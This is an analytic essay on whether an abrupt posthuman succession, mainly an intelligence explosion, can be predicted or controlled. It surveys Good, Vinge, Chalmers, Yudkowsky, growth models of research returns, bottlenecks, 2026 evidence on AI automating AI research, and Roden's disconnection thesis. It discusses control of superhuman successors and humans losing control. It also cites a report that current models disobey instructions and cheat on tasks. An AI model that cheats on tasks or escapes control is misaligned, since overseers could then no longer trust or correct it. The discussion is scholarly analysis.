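# Predicting and controlling a sudden posthuman succession

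## The question and the concepts it needs

In a posthuman succession, posthumans would replace humans as the beings that shape the future, whether humans died out, were displaced or were transformed. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or their technology and is no longer human because of technical change. The usual candidates are artificial intelligences, people with heavily re-engineered brains, and copies of human brains running on computers. Some thinkers expect such a succession to come abruptly. Others doubt that it will come at all, and those who take it seriously have long disagreed about whether anyone could foresee or steer it.

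Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put that dispute into two questions in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked, "Is such progress avoidable?" and, if it isn't, "can events be guided so that we may survive?" He thought it was unavoidable, because every advance in automation brings an advantage that some competitor will want. He was slightly more hopeful about guiding events.

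His paper has examples of all three forms of succession. Humanity might die out. It might survive with a lower status, as animals now do among humans, or minds of roughly human ability might serve as components of larger ones. The best he could imagine asking for was that humans would become their own successors. Transhumanists expect accelerating technology to bring drastic social, economic and, above all, biological change. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes their movement as quasi-utopian.

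### How the word "singularity" came into use

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero. As x shrinks towards zero, the value grows without limit, and at zero the function has no value. Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

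Later writers usually credit the remark to von Neumann, though Ulam's sentence doesn't make clear who in the conversation used the word "singularity". "Essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam may have meant it in that sense or may have been speaking loosely. The remark doesn't mention superhuman machines, and Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind.

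The British statistician I. J. Good described the machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It would be better than any human at every intellectual task, including designing machines, and he called the resulting chain of ever better designs an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was much more reticent about the machines that would follow it, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This willingness to predict the arrival but not what comes after recurs throughout the literature.

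He also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided that it was, in the words Vinge quotes, "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Other quotations of the passage often stop just before this condition.

Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the creation of superhumanly intelligent machines, first in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* and then in the 1993 paper. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He listed several routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.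 He defined the singularity partly by its effect on forecasters, as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) thought it a shame that academic philosophers had neglected the idea, and suggested that this was perhaps because it seemed so speculative. Most discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and privately organised workshops. He found that people used the word "singularity" in three ways. Loosely, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In what he took to be its core sense, it refers to Good's intelligence explosion. In a very strict sense, it refers to a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

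The strict sense rests on an argument that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that machines as capable as humans take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

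$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

The sum never exceeds four, so on these assumptions speed doubles infinitely many times within four years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers thought physical limits would prevent this, but that processing might still go far beyond human capacity before reaching them. He also distinguished this "speed explosion" from Good's idea, because machines' speed and intelligence could each increase without the other.

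Chalmers's article drew 26 contributions to a symposium, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. A book of essays followed, *Singularity Hypotheses*, with an introduction by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012). *Singularity Hypotheses* defines the singularity far more widely than Chalmers's core sense, as an event or phase that will radically change civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. Genetic engineering or nanotechnology could meet that definition without any superhuman mind. The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the singularity was under way, but also described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is a strange announcement under Vinge's definition, though quite ordinary under the loose one.

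### Three ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already tried to sort this out in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an advanced AI research organisation. He complained that people were mashing three schools of thought together into "Singularity paste". In his account, each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce further ones. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so people who expect as much change in the future as they saw in the past will expect too little. The strong claim is that the acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when inventions, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. Yudkowsky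 named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

Yudkowsky named Vinge's school "Event Horizon", after the boundary around a black hole from within which no light escapes. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from one that just has better gadgets. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a smarter mind would do without being equally smart, which would make the future after such minds absolutely unpredictable.

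The core claim of Good's school, to which Yudkowsky also belonged, is that intelligence produces technology, and that technology able to improve intelligence would create a feedback loop. The strong version adds a threshold. If each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces minds far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

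The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky says, but none of them entails the others. If human engineers kept inventing faster and faster for two centuries but never built anything smarter than an engineer, there would be accelerating change with no event horizon and no explosion. If a century of slow research ended in one superhuman mind that could not improve itself and had no successors, its conduct might baffle everyone, even though there had been no accelerating change or explosion. An explosion could also start from a single lucky design in a stagnant period, and its outcome could be foreseeable in outline if the designers had successfully fixed the machines' goals. These scenarios may be unlikely, but each is coherent, so the three ideas need separate evidence. For example, a chart of rising computer speed is evidence about accelerating change, but it is very little evidence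 about whether a superhuman mind would be opaque.

The trouble is worse with the strong claims, because they tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to make predictions about 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, this forecaster is assuming that its effects are predictable, which contradicts the strong event horizon, and that progress will keep its old pace when machines do the research, which contradicts the strong explosion. The event horizon and the explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. The strong explosion includes a prediction that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits, and the strong event horizon rules out predicting what such minds will do.

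### Three senses of discontinuity

People who call the transition "sudden" or "discontinuous" may mean any of three things, and it helps to ask which.

A break in rate is progress far faster than the previous trend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treats economic history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. He calculates that if another shift as large as the last two occurred, the world economy would double about every two weeks. He grants that this seems fantastic, but adds that people in earlier ages would have found it equally absurd for the economy to double several times in one lifetime, as it now does.

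A break in kind brings beings unlike any before. Vinge distinguishes this from a mere increase in speed. He calls a human-like mind running a million times faster than a brain only "weakly" superhuman, and asks whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at enormous speed, would add up to any human insight. Strong superhumanity would be a difference more like the one between the dog and the human. His example is a community of minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the size of a self changes to suit the problem.

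A break in dependence happens when technology no longer needs humans. At present a data centre stops working unless people run the power stations, replace failed parts and manufacture new chips. An industrial system that did all of this for itself would have broken its dependence on humans. The philosopher David Roden bases his account of the posthuman on this sort of independence from human society.

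The senses can occur separately. Self-copying mining machines no cleverer than ants could stop needing people without the change being fast or profound. An economy could double every two weeks while humans remained indispensable to it. So even a very good argument that AI progress will be gradual answers only the worry about rate, and doesn't address the worry that machines will stop depending on people.

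### What there is to predict and what there is to control

"Can anyone predict it?" is at least four questions: whether a succession will happen, when, how fast, and what follows.

Even the question of whether superintelligence will arrive tends to contain a hidden condition. Chalmers argues that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a collective decision to stop the research. His forecast is therefore much weaker than that of Vinge, who also made a claim about politics when he held that the singularity will happen if it can, whatever governments fear or forbid. Someone could accept everything Chalmers says about machines and still think that people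 will, or should, prevent superintelligence.

Chalmers collected some predictions of the timing. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021, an estimate he later gave up, and Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. The first two dates have passed, which counts against the methods behind them (extrapolating hardware, in Yudkowsky's case) but doesn't show that the event will never happen. Chalmers lengthened his own timeframe from decades to "within centuries" so that his argument would not depend on a particular date.

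Speed here means how long the process takes once it has begun. Vinge asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening, and answered that the post-human era would already have begun. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to something smarter, and decades more for the step to superintelligence, but said that years would not be unreasonable.

Claims of unpredictability are strongest about what happens after the succession, but not knowing this doesn't prevent us from being confident about other things. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* points out that we can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions that no human can now conceive, and so expect profound change, without being able to name any of those ideas.

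Control also has two senses. Control of the successor means keeping a more capable being's conduct within limits or purposes that humans chose. Good's condition about docility concerns this kind of control, as do the two methods that Vinge considered and rejected, physical confinement and rules built into the machine's mind. Control of the process means a society's ability to stop, slow or redirect the development that would produce a successor, most obviously through laws against building such machines. A society might be able to stop the process without knowing how to restrain the result, or one laboratory might restrain its own machine perfectly while a rival that nobody can stop builds another without restraints.

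Prediction and control are also separate abilities, and someone can have either without the other. Astronomers can predict when the Moon's shadow will cross a given town a century from now, but they can do nothing to move the shadow. A driver on an unfamiliar road at night steers well without knowing where the road will bend, because her headlights show her each bend in time to turn the wheel.

This kind of control works only if the driver goes no faster than she can see and react. Foresight matters much more when correction along the way is impossible. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, in which small things trigger even the largest slide, and said that humans, as the initiators, have some freedom to set the initial conditions. But he added that it may not be clear what the right nudge is. If the initiators cannot steer the process afterwards, they have to know beforehand where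 it will lead.

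## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He welcomed the prospect, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

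The step about design is close to true by definition, but the explosion is doubtful. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good assumed the process can repeat, with one machine creating a second, the second a third, and so on. Even if the process repeats forever, intelligence can level off if the improvements shrink fast enough. Good's definition also compares the machine with individual people, "however clever", whereas thousands of people, with a great deal of equipment, design modern AI systems. A machine could outdo each of them without outdoing the whole group, at least until there were many copies of it.

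### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic has to say which step fails:

1. There will be AI, meaning machine intelligence at the human level or above.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, meaning intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

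It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise carries Chalmers's condition "absent defeaters" and his generous timeframes.

Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer, and that the emulation would be as intelligent as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it too. He only needs the machine to behave as an intelligent designer would, because the next step of his argument depends on what it builds. He can therefore set aside the objection, which some philosophers would raise, that a computer running an emulation wouldn't really think or wouldn't be conscious.

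The step to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can readily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers notes, getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a perfect copy of someone's brain is only as clever as that person, though it might run faster. Training a large network on data looks much more promising, since developers have made such systems more capable for over a decade by adding data and computing power and by improving the training methods. A critic could argue that systems which learn mostly from human writing will stall near the level of the people who wrote it, but that objection applies to only one method, and developers already train models in other ways,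 for example on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check.

Chalmers bases the step to AI++ on his proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

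So the argument depends mostly on this thesis. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that no contributor to the symposium on his article had focused on it. The thesis is also hard to test, because nobody has a scale on which one mind is 10% more intelligent than another.

Even if the thesis holds, it gives only the number of generations and not how long each one takes. Forty-nine generations would take about half a century at one a year, which would leave a lot of time to react, but less than a year at one a week.

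### The growth model

Later work replaces "intelligence" with quantities that economists can try to measure, and considers how they change over time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three feedback loops. AI might write better AI software, design better chips, or work with robots to build more chips. The software loop gets the most attention because it needs no new factories and so could run faster than the others.

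Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how many researchers' work a fixed stock of chips can do. Let r be the returns to research, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 2, doubling the total research ever done on AI software doubles A twice.

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. With a constant human staff, each doubling would therefore take longer than the one before it, whatever the value of r. But once AI does the research, the workforce doubles every time A does. The research needed goes up by a factor of 2^(1/r) and the workforce by a factor of 2, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. As an equation for the growth rate of A, with c a constant, this is

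$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\,1-1/r}$$

Everything depends on whether r is above or below 1. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | About six doublings in five years, and slowing |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | Ten doublings in five years, at a steady pace |
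| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | The doublings pile up at about 55 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | The doublings pile up at about 20 months |

"Pile up" means that infinitely many doublings would happen before that date, as in Solomonoff's argument about computer speed. In the r = 0.8 row, by contrast, progress slows down even though AI has taken over all of the research and every generation improves the next.

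A modest error in r can therefore reverse the forecast. Someone who estimates r at 1, but could be off by a fifth in either direction, can't say whether full automation would lead to an explosion or a long slowdown. The value of r can also change as a research field matures, because it summarises how hard that particular field is.

Physical limits apply well before anything becomes infinite. A chip can do only so many operations a second, an algorithm can extract only so much from each operation, and r has to fall as software approaches that maximum. Nobody knows how far away the maximum is. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses one estimate that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman doubts this estimate, which extrapolates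 the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula relating a language model's performance to its size and the amount of training data.

The distance to the limit matters more when r is only slightly above 1. In the equation, if r is 2, progress becomes ten times faster once A has grown a hundredfold, which takes about 18 months. If r is 1.2, A has to grow a millionfold first, which takes about 50 months. A field with r = 1.2 might therefore reach the limit before progress had noticeably accelerated.

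The equation also assumes that better software goes to work the moment someone invents it, but developers usually have to train a new model first. Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the generation time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't approach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the fourth doubling would take only about two months, less than a large training run usually takes.

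If every generation instead takes a fixed three months and r is above 1, each generation brings more doublings than the last (about 20% more each time if r is 1.2, once the process is well under way). This is faster than any exponential, but the level of software is still finite on every date. Ord thinks this is an important class of growth that others have neglected. It would still be alarming to live through, but society would have at least the length of one training run between generations. The pile-up dates in the table therefore reflect the most explosive reading of r.

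Economists have been building richer versions of the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, works through a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research (introduced in METR, 2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wants to know whether the rapid growth in AI capabilities of the past five years is about to accelerate.

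### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past and concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

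At r = 0.4, the low end of that range, the model's first three doublings take 6, 17 and 48 months. At r = 3.6, the high end, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months. The range therefore includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above the threshold of 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below it. Estimating r also requires measuring both research input and software output, and the available measures of each are very imperfect. The paper therefore calls for experiments rather than more attempts to estimate r from historical data.

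The historical record has a further problem, because researchers were not the only input that grew. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or roughly a hundredfold in four years. Researchers therefore had far more chips for testing ideas. If the extra chips produced much of the progress, an estimate that credits it all to researchers will put r too high for a world in which AI adds researchers but no chips. This is a reason to think the central estimate of 1.2 is too high, and it is already close to 1.

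### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained case against the explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, arguing that it rests on growth assumptions without enough support. He gives five reasons for doubt: extraordinary claims need strong evidence, good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the inputs to it.

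The evidence for the last of these comes from computer hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. If intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which nobody thinks happened. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear improvements in performance.

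A post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, makes a similar argument using chess. If designing machines is like playing chess, each further gain in skill requires multiplying the computing power. When the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. So Good was wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Whether machine design resembles chess in this respect is an open question in the theory of computation, though the post describes the resemblance as very plausible.

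One reply is that a doubling can be harder than the one before without taking longer. In the table, at r = 1.2, each doubling requires 1.78 times as much research as the last but takes less time, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime. To show that progress would slow, a critic has to show that difficulty grows faster than the workforce, which means that r is below 1.

Both sides cite the history of chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. But an 18-fold increase is only a little over four doublings of effort, and density doubled about twenty times in the same period, which would put r for transistor density at around 5. An industry can therefore have severe diminishing returns in the everyday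 sense and still be far above the threshold.

But Thorstad's point about performance applies here. Transistor density isn't intelligence, and a high r for density doesn't help the argument if doubling density barely improves the chips' contribution to research. Forethought's measure of A avoids part of this difficulty. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI researchers on the same chips, so there is no need to measure how much more intelligent they have become. But a thousand researchers working in parallel don't get results a thousand times as fast as one, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden include this effect in their model, but they had to guess its size too.

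Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's version of the argument. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to being improved. He illustrates an explosion with a case in which recalcitrance falls as the inverse of the system's power. He derives this case by supposing that intelligence doubled every 18 months under constant effort. According to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum outline of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad objects that hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence for fifty years, so recalcitrance has been rising. In the terms of the growth model, Bostrom's case amounts to an infinite r, because constant effort would keep producing doublings at the same pace for ever. The effort behind chips in fact grew enormously, so Thorstad is right to reject Bostrom's inference.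 But r could still be finite and greater than 1.

Thorstad thinks that anyone predicting such extreme growth needs a correspondingly strong argument, though he does not claim that diminishing returns are decisive. He is right that neither Good nor Chalmers provides such an argument, since Good only asserts that improvement continues and Chalmers's argument requires gains to always remain proportionate. The later estimates do not provide one either, but they give a reason not to dismiss the idea, because the data do not establish whether r is above or below 1.

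Defenders have also retreated to a weaker hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity* responds to the recent philosophical critics with philosophical and empirical arguments. It defines the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems can contribute to AI research. This definition no longer requires minds that are orders of magnitude beyond ours, so someone could accept it and still agree with Thorstad about the stronger hypothesis.

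### Chips and time

A million automated researchers could think of far more experiments than anyone has the chips to run. If progress depends on running those experiments, the extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well one input can stand in for another. If it's above 1, enough researchers can make up for scarce chips by planning better experiments or extracting more from each result. If it's below 1, the scarcer input limits progress however abundant the other becomes. In that case a software explosion would be possible only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off by themselves, and there's no sign of that.

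*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate this number from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result depended on what counted as an experiment. In the baseline version, which assumes that the same amount of computing power always allows the same amount of experimentation, researchers and chips appeared to be substitutes. The other version assumes that useful experiments must be near the scale of the best current models, so they need more computing power as models grow. In that version researchers and chips appeared to be complements, which would make the explosion stall. Both estimates rest on four companies and about a decade of data, so neither is very solid.

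A lot depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson accept that improving algorithms often takes expensive experiments and that training a system from scratch takes months, but they think workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. Researchers could test ideas on small models, improve a model after its main training instead of starting again, or use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. Shorter runs would also reduce Ord's generation time, but the most explosive kind of growth would require it to keep falling towards zero.

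Scale-dependent algorithms are a problem for this reply. The transformer (the network design behind current language models) and "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the network for each input) are two of the most important advances in the field. Tillman and Davidson note that both help only at large scale. An automated researcher with a small budget could have tried either one, seen little benefit and moved on. If future breakthroughs are like this, small experiments will miss many of the ideas that matter most.

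Data might also run short, or AI might excel in the laboratory without being much use in the real world. Davidson thinks neither would stop an explosion. AI companies hold most of the numbers that would help settle these disagreements, such as how well results from small experiments have carried over to large models, and Forethought argues for publishing them.

### How strong the loop is now

*When Machines Improve Machines* recounts software engineer Ramez Naam's long-standing argument that machines improving machines would be less novel than it sounds, because engineers already use their latest technology to build the next generation. Chip designers, for example, have needed computers for decades. On this view, people and machines have long improved technology together, and the important question is how much faster this process becomes as AI takes over more of the human work.

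In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that rates its AI system, Claude, as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. "Leading" means that Claude completed the work with only high-level supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders cannot check them. AI also wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025.

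These shares can make the speedup seem larger than it is. Suppose that AI took over 26% of the work and finished it instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times faster. The calculation is rough, because AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. But it explains how Claude could lead a quarter of the research while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same month, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. The slow steps become the bottleneck, as human review of code already has at Anthropic.

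OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced an OpenAI chart of the dollar value of the AI that its median researcher uses each day. That value rose from close to zero in February to around $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But the chart doesn't measure results, and researchers can spend a lot on attempts that fail. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), Naam interpreted OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat.

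Results from outside tests are mixed too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a prerequisite for original research, but it doesn't require a model to find out what works, because somebody has already done that.

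METR ran a test closer to real AI research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which hobbyists and researchers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimised code from a March 2026 record and allowed them to spend up to $10,000 on computing. The models made only small contributions.

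The starting point matters because earlier competitors had already found most of the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this situation by comparing an AI agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot picks everything within its reach, and people still need to climb for the rest. When a company first gets such a robot, it sees a burst of progress, which fades unless the robot's reach keeps growing. A sudden jump in what AI contributes therefore isn't in itself evidence of a feedback loop, since it might only reflect the low branches being cleared for the first time. Evidence of a loop would be a reach that grows faster because the robots are helping to build the next robots.

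*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), published on 28 September 2026, is the strongest recent statement that the loop may soon take hold. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced AI. They also argue that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. If so, years of progress might fit into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group wrote in a personal capacity and cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

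According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the authors estimate that, if nothing stalls the process, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year's research would take about five weeks. In the growth model above, this would need an r of about 2 with a first doubling of six months, or an r of 1.2 with a first doubling of about two months. Either is possible, but both are at the fast end of what the evidence supports. The paper lists things that might stall the process: models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more. The authors think that the explosion hasn't begun, but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

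The range of signatories is impressive, and several of them can see data that outsiders can't. But their support doesn't independently confirm the earlier estimates, because Eth and Davidson are both among the authors. Expert opinion also divides roughly by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff may see more of the evidence, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to take jobs at these companies.

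Better measurements would help, though perhaps less than hoped. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. People with different assumptions can fit the same new evidence into their own view, much as steady doublings fit an r slightly above 1 about as well as an r slightly below it. Existing benchmarks are not sufficient for forecasting automated research, and almost everything else outsiders know comes from what the companies choose to release.

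## Posthuman succession as a break with human society

Doubts about the intelligence explosion don't rule out a posthuman succession, because posthumans might come about in other ways. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, David Roden (2013) describes what he calls speculative posthumanism, the view that technical alteration could eventually give today's humans descendants that are no longer human. His account requires neither self-improving machines nor minds greater than human ones.

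Roden claims only that such a future is metaphysically and technically possible, and gives no probability or date. Vinge's singularity is one way it could happen, but even if that proved impossible, synthetic organisms or a long series of changes to human brains might still produce posthumans. This makes Roden's claim easier to defend than Vinge's but less informative, since accepting it does not by itself give anyone a reason to expect posthumans this century, or ever.

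Roden's main argument that technology could produce posthumans is that natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and nothing about the present period suggests that such novelty has ended. This is a good reason not to treat humans as the final product of evolution, but it is weaker support for the claim about technology, since evolution had billions of years and didn't depend on engineers. Roden accepts that nobody yet knows whether the technologies he discusses would work, and he argues that nobody could foresee what the posthumans they might produce would be like.

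Roden is also careful to write "alteration" where others write "enhancement". Transhumanists think people should use technology to improve capacities such as intelligence and empathy. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls it an "egregious mistake" to confuse their ethical view with his, which is only about what could exist. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Dr. David Roden* notes that even people who want humanity to give up some technologies can accept speculative posthumanism. They can agree that posthumans are possible and still want to prevent them.

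The neutral word also allows for successors who have lost something. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, imagines people who share their thoughts through a virtual reality in which every slight variation has a meaning. Language instead uses separate symbols that speakers can tell apart. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without a language in which to evaluate them. If he was right, people who gave up language for the new medium might eventually stop having beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, while gaining a way of thinking that no human has. "Enhancement" would describe this change poorly. Roden grants that the example rests on disputed theories of mind and may be wrong.

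### The disconnection thesis

Roden distinguishes two senses of "human" to explain what ceasing to be human would involve. In the narrow sense, humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*. In the wide sense, anything is human if it depends on the system of people, institutions, languages and machines to keep functioning and also contributes to that system. Roden calls the whole system, which includes things like toothbrushes and pet pigs, the Wide Human.

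People and the systems they have built depend on each other. Cities and financial markets stop working without people, much as an animal dies without its organs. People can do arithmetic with large numbers only because they have learned written numerals and routines such as long division. Technology has even changed human biology. Early herders unknowingly altered their descendants' bodies because dairy farming gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults.

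Next comes descent, which has to cover more than children. Roden defines it recursively, meaning that the definition starts with a first generation and then gives a rule for reaching the next. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process, and the cause of that process is either

1. a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or both, or
2. another wide human descendant.

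Suppose engineers build a machine, the machine designs a second machine, and the second creates a synthetic organism. The first machine is a wide human descendant under the first clause, and the second machine and the organism are under the second, as would be anything they produced. A new toothbrush is also a wide human descendant, so descent alone doesn't make something posthuman.

The definition of a posthuman adds the break. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if

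1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

This is the disconnection thesis. (Roden's earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, instead uses the name for the possibility that humans could neither understand nor evaluate posthuman lives.) The words "technical alteration" exclude a pig that escapes and lives wild in a forest. The second clause covers beings that never belonged to human society, such as a robot built on an asteroid by machines that had already become independent.

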